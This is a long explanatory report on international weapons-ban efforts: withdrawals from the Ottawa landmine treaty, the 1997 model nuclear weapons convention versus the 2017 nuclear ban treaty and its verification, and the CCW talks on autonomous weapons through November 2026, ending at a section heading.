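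The five governments cited the security situation in their region. Russia is not bound by the treaty and has laid mines widely in Ukraine, so in a war only the defenders would be barred from using them. Campaigners reply that mines harm a country's own people long after a war. Mark Hiznay, an editor of Landmine Monitor, said that clearing the land "can take decades and enormous resources". Overton (2026) warns in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* that the purchase could reverse decades of humanitarian progress.

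Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Ehrlich's first draft had allowed withdrawal on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events threatened a state's supreme interests. Mexico wanted to stop states from leaving during a war, when the ban would matter most. The final text requires six months' notice, and if the state is in an armed conflict when that period expires, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends. The United States had asked in Oslo for almost the opposite, a right to leave if attacked.

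In 2025, Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead. It argued that it had joined in very different circumstances and that Russia was using mines without restraint. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not permit suspension, and Landmine Monitor calls the move unlawful. The clause kept Ukraine formally in the treaty but did not make it comply. Landmine Monitor has found that Ukraine is using anti-personnel mines.

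The withdrawals give some support to Lavrov's warning. They also came from states that had been hesitant at the start. Finland and the three Baltic states attended the Oslo conference only as observers, and Finland declined to sign. Poland took part but pushed for more time to destroy its stocks. All five joined between 2003 and 2012, when war with Russia seemed much less likely, and left after the invasion of Ukraine made it seem more likely. Norway, which also borders Russia and hosted the 1997 negotiations, has stayed in the treaty.

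## Nuclear weapons: from a full model convention to a short ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, bans its parties from making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Twenty years earlier, a group of lawyers, engineers and physicists had written a far more detailed draft treaty that set out, step by step, how the nuclear-armed states would disarm. Two governments circulated that draft at the United Nations, but states never negotiated on it. The shorter 2017 treaty leaves much of its verification to later decisions, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

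### The model convention

In July 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised unanimously that states must pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament "under strict and effective international control", which gave treaty drafters a legal argument to build on. The following April, a group coordinated by the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy in New York published the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention to show what a disarmament treaty might contain. It borrowed much of its structure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force the same month.

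The model set out five phases, counted from the treaty's entry into force:

1. Within one year, states would declare all their nuclear weapons, materials and facilities, take their weapons off alert and stop making more.
2. Within two years, they would remove all weapons from the places where they were deployed.
3. Within five years, the United States and Russia would each cut their stocks to 1,000 warheads, and Britain, France and China to 100 each.
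4. Within ten years, the limits would fall to 50 and 10.
5. Within 15 years, states would destroy the rest.

The United States and Russia would make the deepest cuts first, which answered China's argument that it should not have to disarm until they had. The drafters put many of the numbers in square brackets, the usual diplomatic sign that a figure is open to negotiation.

A new agency would run the system, with a conference of all parties, a smaller executive council and a technical staff. It would routinely inspect declared sites, carry out challenge inspections of suspicious ones, and use satellites, fixed sensors and air samples. The model banned the production of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, the materials that can go directly into a bomb. If a state broke the rules, the agency could start with consultations and eventually take the case to the UN Security Council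 or the General Assembly.

The model convention also relied on ordinary citizens, who would have a duty to report violations and a right to protection if they did, including asylum abroad. A secret weapons programme needs many workers, any of whom might know something inspectors had missed. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear centre, gave a British newspaper details of the country's weapons programme. Israel imprisoned him for 18 years. The drafters presumably included asylum because the states where people most needed protection would be the least likely to provide it.

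Even this system could not have proved that every weapon was gone. When the US Department of Energy published its plutonium accounts in 1996, its records listed 2.8 tonnes more than it could find in its stores, out of about 111 tonnes that the country had made or acquired. The department attributed the gap mainly to measurement errors and material stuck in equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a figure of eight kilograms per bomb, so 2.8 tonnes would be enough for 350 bombs. Inspectors would face similar gaps in every country with a long history of production, and a few hidden bombs would matter far more in a world without nuclear weapons.

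### Why no nuclear-armed state negotiated on it

In November 1997, the UN circulated the model convention as an official document at the request of Costa Rica, which has no army and had also sponsored the outside draft on prison inspections in 1980. The drafters revised the text in 2007 to reflect developments since the first version. India, Pakistan and North Korea had all tested nuclear weapons by then. Costa Rica and Malaysia asked the UN to circulate the new version, which reached all members in January 2008.

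However, any member state can have a document circulated, and other states do not have to discuss it. Malaysia had also led a yearly General Assembly resolution since 1996 calling for negotiations on a nuclear weapons convention. Large majorities passed it, and China, India, Pakistan and North Korea voted for it in some years. They risked little by doing so, because they knew that the United States, Russia, Britain and France opposed it. India would disarm only as part of a universal agreement, and Pakistan would not disarm before India.

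The four opponents said they preferred to move in steps, starting with the nuclear test ban and a treaty to end the production of bomb material. But those steps depended largely on the Conference on Disarmament, where Pakistan blocked work on the bomb material treaty from 2009. The opponents also still relied on nuclear deterrence, the threat of nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack. The model described how they could disarm safely, but they had not decided to disarm. Its thorough verification chapter therefore addressed only one of their objections, and probably not the main one.

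The text gained some official standing. In October 2008 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, called it "a good starting point" for negotiations. In 2010 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took note of his proposal at a conference to review that treaty, but they did not agree to begin work on a convention. The NPT recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states and requires them to negotiate towards disarmament, while all other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons.

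### A ban without the nuclear-armed states

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which doctors' groups launched in 2007, at first campaigned for a convention like the model. Between about 2010 and 2013 it turned to a short treaty that would simply prohibit nuclear weapons. States without them could negotiate such a treaty and bring it into force even if every nuclear-armed state stayed away.

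The bans on landmines and cluster munitions were the obvious precedents for a short nuclear ban. Article 36, a British group that argued early for this approach, was founded by people who had led the campaign against cluster munitions. Supporters reasoned that the model convention let nuclear-armed states control the timetable, since nothing could happen until they agreed, and that a ban would take away that control. A ban would also put nuclear weapons in the same legal category as biological and chemical weapons, which states had outlawed before most stocks were destroyed. Supporters expected it to make nuclear weapons harder to defend in public. The technical details would be left until a nuclear-armed state wanted to join.

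Some supporters of the model convention doubted that this would work. A landmine ban had protected people even though the countries with the largest armies had not joined, because many of its parties had mines to destroy. Nearly all the likely parties to a nuclear ban had already promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, so the new treaty would barely change what they did. It could affect arsenals only through pressure on governments that had rejected it.

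The new strategy also depended on shifting the debate from military balance to human suffering. The 2010 NPT conference helped by expressing "deep concern" at the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, as SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, notes. Norway held the first intergovernmental conference on those consequences in Oslo in March 2013, and Mexico and Austria each held another in 2014. Attendance grew from 127 states in Oslo to 158 at Austria's conference in Vienna, where the United States and Britain took part for the first time.

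Delegates heard that no relief organisation could cope with a nuclear explosion in a city, and that even a regional nuclear war could cool the climate enough to cause famine far away. They also heard about accidents and false alarms that had nearly led to the use of nuclear weapons. Much of this research was not new, but non-nuclear governments had rarely had a forum to discuss it as their own concern. Austria pledged in Vienna to work to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and more than 120 states later endorsed the pledge.

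Human Rights Now, a Japanese campaign group, says the three conferences led to the treaty. ICAN Australia's *The Nuclear Weapon Ban Treaty* also says they "clarified the urgent need" for a ban. Both groups favor the treaty, but the sequence of events supports their account. The same governments had spent 15 years voting for a nuclear weapons convention without starting negotiations, and began them within three years of the Oslo conference's follow-up meetings in Mexico and Vienna.

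A UN working group in Geneva considered several treaty designs in 2016, including a comprehensive convention, a short ban, a framework agreement with more detailed treaties to follow, and a mixture of these. In August it recommended, by 68 votes to 22 with 13 abstentions, that the General Assembly open negotiations on a ban. That October an Assembly committee approved the plan by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained and North Korea voted in favour.

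Before the committee vote, the United States sent its NATO allies a paper urging them to vote no rather than abstain. It warned them that a ban could interfere with joint nuclear planning even if they never joined. The paper counts against critics' claim that the treaty is irrelevant, because the American government evidently expected it to have some effect.

### The vote and the membership

The negotiations took about four weeks in New York in 2017. The conference president, Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica, drafted the text after a first round of debate. Campaigners and the Red Cross could speak and propose wording. Some campaigners wanted an explicit ban on financing nuclear weapons, but the states did not include one.

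States adopted the treaty on 7 July by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands, whose parliament had pressed it to take part, cast the vote against. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did every other NATO member and American allies such as Japan, South Korea and Australia. The United States, Britain and France said that day that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it".

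The treaty could enter into force once any 50 states had ratified it, unlike the 1996 test ban, which needs ratification by specific named states. Honduras provided the fiftieth ratification on 24 October 2020, and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*.

As of late November 2026, the treaty had 75 parties and 26 other signatories, 101 states in total, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a republished UN News report. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) listed 95 signatures and 74 ratifications for March. Four of those 74 states (the Cook Islands, Mongolia, Niue and Sri Lanka) had joined without signing, so the total was then 99. Matangi Tonga's *Tonga signs three key UN treaties on nuclear disarmament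 and ocean conservation* (2026) reported one of the later additions, in July.

The parties include South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and dismantled them, and Kazakhstan, which gave up the Soviet weapons left on its territory. Mexico, Indonesia, Nigeria, Austria, Ireland and New Zealand have also joined. Brazil signed on the first day but had not ratified by March. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017 but later decided not to sign, and has since joined NATO.

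Germany explained the alliance's objection when it attended the parties' first meeting as an observer in 2022. Its delegate said that joining the treaty "would collide with our membership in NATO including nuclear deterrence", according to the Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty*. He also cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### Verification in the two texts

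The final treaty has 20 articles, and Articles 3 and 4 contain most of its verification rules. A new party must declare within 30 days whether it has or once had nuclear weapons and whether it hosts another state's. It does not have to list materials, delivery vehicles or facilities.

Article 3 requires states without nuclear weapons to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, whose inspectors check that nuclear material in civilian use does not go into weapons. A state that had stricter IAEA checks in force when the treaty took effect must keep them, but Article 3 does not require other states to accept such checks.

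Article 4 offers nuclear-armed states two ways to join. A state can destroy its weapons first and then join, after which it must cooperate with a "competent international authority" that verifies the elimination. This route applies only to states that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017, so South Africa did not have to use it. Alternatively, a state can join while it still has weapons. It must then:

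- take the weapons out of operational status immediately
- submit a legally binding plan for destroying them within 60 days
- negotiate the plan with the authority and have the parties approve it
- destroy the weapons by a deadline that the first meeting of parties would set
- accept IAEA safeguards strong enough to give credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material

The treaty did not create the authority or say what its inspectors could see. The parties must designate it later, and if a nuclear-armed state joins before they do, the UN Secretary-General must call a special meeting. States that host another country's weapons face lighter requirements. They must have the weapons removed by a deadline and then declare the removal, but Article 4 does not assign anyone to check it.

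| Subject | Model convention, 1997 and 2007 | Treaty of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Five phases over 15 years | Deadline left to the first meeting of parties |
| Verifying body | New agency with its own technical staff | Authority to be designated later; IAEA for civilian material |
| Declarations | All weapons, materials, facilities and delivery vehicles | Whether a state has, had or hosts weapons |
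| Inspection of suspicious sites | Challenge inspections by the agency | No procedure beyond IAEA safeguards |
| Bomb material | Ban on production | No ban on production as such; IAEA safeguards |
| Citizens who report violations | Duty to report, with protection and asylum | Not mentioned |
| Disputes | Agency, UN bodies and the International Court of Justice | Consultation or other peaceful means; the parties' meeting may help |

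The treaty contains little of the model convention's machinery. Both texts ban the same main activities, but any treaty based on the Chemical Weapons Convention would do the same, so the overlap is weak evidence of borrowing. The treaty's requirement for a binding, time-limited and verified plan is closer to the model, although diplomats had used such phrases for years. The model's drafters and Costa Rica helped keep the idea of a negotiated prohibition alive at the UN. But the treaty followed a different strategy, and states might well have adopted it even if nobody had written the model.

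### Weak safeguards and unchanged arsenals

The most technical criticism concerns Article 3. The comprehensive safeguards agreement dates from the early 1970s and in practice focused on material that states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Sweden and Switzerland wanted the new treaty to require the protocol, but other states regarded it as voluntary and refused.

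Supporters reply that the NPT does not require the protocol either, and that the new treaty forbids parties to abandon a protocol they already had when the treaty took effect. On this point the new treaty is slightly stricter than the NPT. Its drafters still missed an opportunity, because they knew about Iraq's secret nuclear programme, which was discovered after the NPT was written. The treaty also requires more of states that disarm under Article 4 than of states that never had nuclear weapons, even though either could start a secret programme.

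The American and European critics also say that the treaty could weaken the NPT. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* summarises their fear that it may deepen existing splits over disarmament. The critics point to Article 18, which preserves parties' earlier treaty obligations only "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty". So far there is little evidence of harm. No state has left the NPT in favour of the ban. The NPT's review conferences have failed three times in a row, but the first failure, in 2015, was over the Middle East and came before the ban existed. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over wording about a Ukrainian nuclear plant.

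The charge that the treaty has not reduced arsenals is harder to answer. The world had about 15,000 nuclear warheads in 2017 and still has more than 12,000. The number fell mainly because the United States and Russia dismantled warheads they had already retired. The president of the General Assembly told the parties in November 2026 that the total was expected to grow. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February without a replacement, allAfrica reported.

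The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* says the ban can "further delegitimize" nuclear weapons but accepts that it won't remove them by itself, and supporters do not claim otherwise. As evidence of stigma, campaigners cite a November 2022 declaration by leaders of the G20 group of large economies that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". The treaty's parties had condemned all nuclear threats five months earlier. But Russia's threats over Ukraine had alarmed many governments that reject the treaty, and they would probably have wanted such a statement anyway.

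Finance offers somewhat better evidence because investors can act without their governments. In January 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced that it would sell its holdings in nuclear weapons producers, citing social and international changes. The Netherlands had voted against the treaty six months earlier. Article 1 bans parties from assisting prohibited activities, and campaigners read this as covering investment, though the text does not mention money. Governments pay for nuclear weapons mostly from their budgets, so divestment is likely to embarrass contractors more than it delays weapons production.

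The remaining reply is that the parties can add details later, since Article 8 lets them adopt further measures for verified elimination, including additional protocols. One practical reason to wait is that inspectors would need different rules for Britain's submarines and Russia's much larger and more varied forces. Another is that a state about to disarm would want to negotiate over access to its own sites. Postponing the rules made the treaty easier to conclude in 2017, but a government considering disarmament still cannot tell what inspections it would have to accept.

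### Filling the verification gap

The parties began to supply the details at their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022. They decided that a nuclear-armed state that joins must destroy its weapons within ten years, with a possible extension of up to five, and that host states must remove foreign weapons within 90 days. The preparatory work by outside researchers included a 2019 study by the physicists Moritz Kütt and Zia Mian on how to set the deadline for destruction.

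The Vienna meeting also agreed a 50-point action plan and created a scientific advisory group (Article 36, *Vienna treaty meeting challenges nuclear possession, commits to practical action*). Mian became one of the group's first two chairs, so a scientist who had worked on the problem from outside gained a formal advisory role. A separate working group of states considered the competent authority. Elimination under Article 4 was on the agenda again in March 2025 (United Nations, 2025), but the parties had still not designated an authority.

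Much of the technical work has taken place outside the treaty. In 2014 the United States and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, set up a disarmament verification partnership of experts from states with and without nuclear weapons. Among other problems, it studied how to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its destruction counts. Measurements detailed enough to prove this could also reveal the warhead's design, which governments keep secret partly to stop other countries copying it.

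In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way around the problem. The owner of the warhead secretly loads each detector in an array with a starting count. Inspectors then send neutrons through the warhead to the detectors. If a genuine warhead should let *T* neutrons reach a particular detector, the owner starts that detector at *N* − *T*. The final count is then

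(*N* − *T*) + *T* = *N*.

Every detector ends close to the same number, *N*, so the inspectors learn nothing about the warhead's shape. A fake that lets through *S* instead of *T* gives *N* − *T* + *S*, which is noticeably different from *N*.

A dishonest owner could choose starting counts that make the fake pass. To prevent this, the inspectors also measure a trusted reference warhead, and decide at random which set of loaded detectors to use on each object. If the owner prepared one set for the fake and another for the reference warhead, the inspectors would swap them half the time and detect the cheating. After ten independent rounds, the chance of escaping detection would be about one in a thousand.

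Researchers at Princeton later demonstrated the method on arrangements of metal cubes. It still requires a reference warhead that everyone trusts, such as one that inspectors pick at random from a deployed missile. It also cannot find a warhead that the owner has hidden elsewhere. The model convention tried to address that problem with challenge inspections and reports from citizens.

### The first review conference

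The parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel. Forty-six states attended as observers, up from the 31 that the Arms Control Association counted at the 2025 meeting. The parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

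The treaty's member states rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" in their joint declaration and called on all other states to join, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also asked nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, citing the risks of using AI in command and early-warning systems. Consensus was easier to reach than at the NPT conference earlier in the year because the governments that rely on deterrence had no vote.

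The review conference's main practical result was a UN-managed programme to help people harmed by nuclear use and testing, whom the treaty requires parties to assist. The programme will match affected communities with governments and organisations that offer money or expertise. The parties put off creating a trust fund, so it depends on voluntary offers. They also agreed a plan for recruiting more members, according to nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026). Perera's *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (2026) reports that the parties made the 15-member scientific advisory group permanent.

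Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, told reporters that the conference had influenced nuclear-armed states. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and French legislators had voted during the conference to widen compensation for test victims. The timing suggests a link, but veterans and test victims in both countries had campaigned on these issues for decades. Neither step affects British or French nuclear weapons.

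## Autonomous weapons: a campaign inside a forum that needs consensus

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Navies have used ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles this way for decades, and newer drones can search an area for vehicles or people. Supporters of the nuclear ban wrote their treaty without the nuclear-armed states, but the campaign against autonomous weapons has spent 13 years mostly inside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where Russia, the United States and Israel each have a veto. Diplomats have adopted several of the campaign's ideas, but in November 2026 they could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

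### From a total ban to a two-part treaty

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before armies acquired them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition now called Stop Killer Robots, launched in London the following April. Several of its founders had worked on the landmine and cluster munition bans, but this time they had no injured civilians to show governments. Their closest precedent was the CCW's own pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers.

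Governments responded quickly at first. CCW members agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts and held one each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they created a standing group of government experts, open to every member.

Researchers and company founders supported the campaign in two open letters. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed the first, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in July 2015. They warned of an arms race and called for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control". In the second, in August 2017, the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies appealed to the CCW. The letters made it harder to dismiss the subject as science fiction, but they contained no treaty text, and the talks had begun before the first letter was published.

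The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, the British group that later argued for a short treaty banning nuclear weapons. The group began promoting the idea in 2013. Governments could not agree on which machines counted as autonomous weapons, but the phrase let them discuss instead what a person must know and decide before an attack.

The campaign published its proposed treaty elements in 2019, and Docherty's 2020 briefing paper explained them. States would accept a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. They would ban systems that humans cannot control in this way and systems that use sensor data to target people. Other autonomous systems would remain legal, but their users would have to understand them and limit where and for how long they operated. These elements were narrower than the total ban proposed in 2012, which might have covered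 the missile defences that many navies already relied on.

The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a similar combination of bans and regulations in 2021. In 2023 a group of states that included Argentina, Costa Rica and the Philippines submitted a draft protocol based on meaningful human control. So some states took up the outsiders' main idea, but the members never agreed to negotiate on that draft.

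### Votes in New York, talks in Geneva

The CCW's December 2021 review conference ended without binding controls (Klare, 2022, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*). Amnesty International UK compared the deadlock with those that preceded the landmine and cluster munition treaties, and said campaigners now believed a separate process might be necessary. But no government offered to host one, and the talks stayed in Geneva.

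Supporters used the UN General Assembly to put pressure on the CCW. In December 2023 the Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General for a report on autonomous weapons. A year later it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York, where states outside the CCW could take part. The Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross had asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026.

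In November 2023, CCW members gave their experts the more modest task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). The group's three-year mandate was the longest it had received, but members asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, kept a draft known as the rolling text and revised it as the talks went on.

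Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew fast. Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament monitoring group, counted 42 states ready to negotiate on the rolling text in September 2025. The number passed 70 in March 2026, after a group of African states joined the call, according to WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs the monitoring group. By September 2026 it was 76. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that 70 of those states were CCW members, a majority of the CCW's 128.

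Larger figures also circulated, but they measure different things. On 29 October 2026 a committee of the General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for the CCW to begin negotiating "an instrument", which need not be binding. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The United States had voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024. Stop Killer Robots told Newsweek that 130 countries favoured a binding instrument (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). At the review conference itself, it counted 98.

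### What the experts kept and cut

By December 2025 the expert group's working document, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the two-part structure. It would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It said commanders should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself, and should be able to switch it off in time. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement.

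These measures closely resemble the campaign's proposals, but diplomats had weakened them. "Context-appropriate" replaced "meaningful", so a government could argue that a fast-moving battle called for less control. "Judgement" was the term the Pentagon had used in its policy since 2012. Most of the measures on control were phrased as things states "should" do. A ban on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law adds little, because using such a weapon is already illegal.

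The largest omission was a ban on targeting people. The Red Cross committee (ICRC, 2026) asked the experts in August to add one. It also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as a tank but not a house that soldiers were using. The December text said only that states should restrict the weapons to "military objects".

The experts cut more from the draft at their last session, which ended in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch reported that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The experts removed references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons, and narrowed the text's coverage from all international law to humanitarian law. They also removed language on predictability, reliability and traceability, some of which had already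 dropped out of the draft once, as participants complained at an earlier meeting covered by Reaching Critical Will. Russia and the United States also secured the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarised a Washington Post investigation.

The Ukrainian site InternetUA, reporting on the same investigation, said American and Russian officials made many changes over about 15 hours in a closed session. There were no cameras or civil society groups present, so the campaigners who had spent years shaping the draft in open meetings were absent for the final edits. The American and Russian delegations each had around ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as the others, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

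Human Rights Watch still thought the result was a sufficient basis for negotiations because it affirmed the need for human control and kept some restrictions. A delegate at the session also called the elements "a solid basis for carrying this work forward", according to a UN transcript.

The campaign can fairly claim to have influenced how governments frame the problem, but it shares the credit with the Red Cross, and with France and Germany, which had also promoted combining bans with regulations. Similar wording can also come from older treaties. For example, the December text let states keep banned weapons for training "only in the minimum quantity necessary", which is close to the Mine Ban Treaty's rule on training mines.

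### The review conference of November 2026

Three proposals preceded the conference. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of the year. On 22 October, fifty states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. The next day Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee handling the issue, circulated a compromise that allowed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. It kept the two points that mattered most to the campaign: states would "negotiate", and the result would be a "protocol", the CCW's term for a binding treaty.

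The conference opened on 16 November with a procedural dispute. According to *Russian bid to sideline the EU* (Løvold, 2026), diplomats had expected Russia to object to the usual practice of letting observers speak, including the European Union and campaigners. Russia blocked the agenda that day, and *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) confirms that observer rights were the cause.

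A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal early in the week, and a dozen states wanted the one-year deadline. The majority then gave up one word after another to try to win over Russia and the United States. The table is based on the account by Løvold, who works for a group that advocates a treaty.

| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate | A protocol by 2028 |
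| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol; then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol"; then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
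| Saturday, about 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument |

By 2:00 the majority had given up any promise of a binding result. Russia still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were cut. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

The meeting ended before 5:00 on Saturday 21 November. Any member can block the expert group's recommendation on whether the instrument should be binding, so the majority's concessions secured two more years of talks but no commitment about the outcome.

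### The governments' positions and the case for consensus

Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough. It has also said, in a working paper described by Jurist, that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that diplomats told the Guardian Russia was deliberately filibustering, while the American delegates were looking for a statement that everyone could accept.

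The United States nevertheless opposed binding rules and wants each state to apply humanitarian law through its own controls. Its 2025 security strategy promises that America will dominate autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Israel, which also makes and exports such systems, joined the United States and Russia in opposing a binding text, as Reuters reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, published in The Jerusalem Post.

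China was more accommodating. The Guardian listed it with Iran, Ukraine and several European states as supporting or willing to accept a new protocol. But since 2018 China has defined the weapons it considers unacceptable very narrowly. Such a weapon must, among other things, be impossible to switch off and able to learn by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. A protocol with that definition might not affect any weapon now in use.

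The positions of some American allies are unclear. The Guardian named France and Germany among the countries that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement, although both had joined the October call for a strict mandate. They may have wanted to start negotiations without committing to the result. Britain had not joined the call.

Supporters of the CCW argue that rules are worth more if the states with the weapons accept them. Landmines provide the best evidence. The United States, Russia and China all rejected the Ottawa treaty but accepted some limits by joining the CCW's weaker protocol on mines. The Swiss foreign ministry called the November mandate "a significant step forward" in a press release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). A diplomat told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility". *Thorny UN talks on regulating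 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Brazil, one of the seven states behind the strictest proposal, had also warned against leaving with nothing.

This argument is weaker now that the CCW no longer produces protocols. It adopted the last one, on unexploded munitions, in 2003. Keeping the military powers in the negotiations has also let them rewrite the text without promising to accept it. On the other hand, the American position has changed since 2024 and could change again. But the decision on whether the text will be binding will probably come in late 2028, before the next American president takes office.

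### Why autonomy is hard to verify

A weapon's autonomy depends largely on its software. A drone that attacks by itself may have the same camera, processor, radio and warhead as one that waits for an operator's approval. The only difference may be a setting that a soldier could change shortly before launch. Satellite images can show how many drones are on an airfield, but not how that setting is configured.

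On-site inspections would work little better, because the owner could load different code after the inspectors left. Governments would also resist showing the code to an adversary, because knowing how a weapon recognises tanks would make it easier for the adversary to disguise its own.

Evidence from the battlefield is also ambiguous. In 2021 a UN panel on Libya reported that forces there had used weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, that could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen its own target in any particular attack, and the manufacturer said its operators make that decision. Wreckage can show what a drone could do, but often not which mode it was in. A landmine is easier to judge, because the mine itself is evidence of a violation once investigators know who laid it.

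Even a genuine record of human approval may not show that anyone considered the decision carefully. The Guardian cited reports that the American military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If 20 officers shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. An inspector could confirm that an officer had pressed a button, but would still have to judge whether the officer had time to question the machine's output.

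The rolling text offers national procedures instead of international checks. Each state would review the legality of a new weapon, test it in realistic conditions and train its operators. It would also keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command and investigate possible violations itself. Governments could voluntarily exchange information about their legal reviews, but could withhold anything sensitive for security or commercial reasons. There would be no inspectors, and no international body would receive compliance reports. In its 2020 paper, the campaign said a treaty should have reporting and verification provisions, but it did not design them.

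Two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposed a more ambitious system in 2013. An army would record each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. It would keep the record secret but compute a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the record, and deposit it with an international body. If another state later questioned the attack, the army could show the record to investigators, who would recompute the hash and check that it matched the deposited one.

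The hash would prove that nobody had changed the record since the deposit, but not that the record was true or that the army had recorded every attack. The system would therefore do more to help an honest government clear itself than to expose a dishonest one.

Better verification technology would not by itself have saved the November mandate, because Russia and the United States objected to binding rules themselves, and neither offered to accept them in return for stronger checks. But weak verification would matter more if a treaty existed, since an army that kept its operators in control could not be sure that its enemy was doing the same.

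### Leaving the CCW

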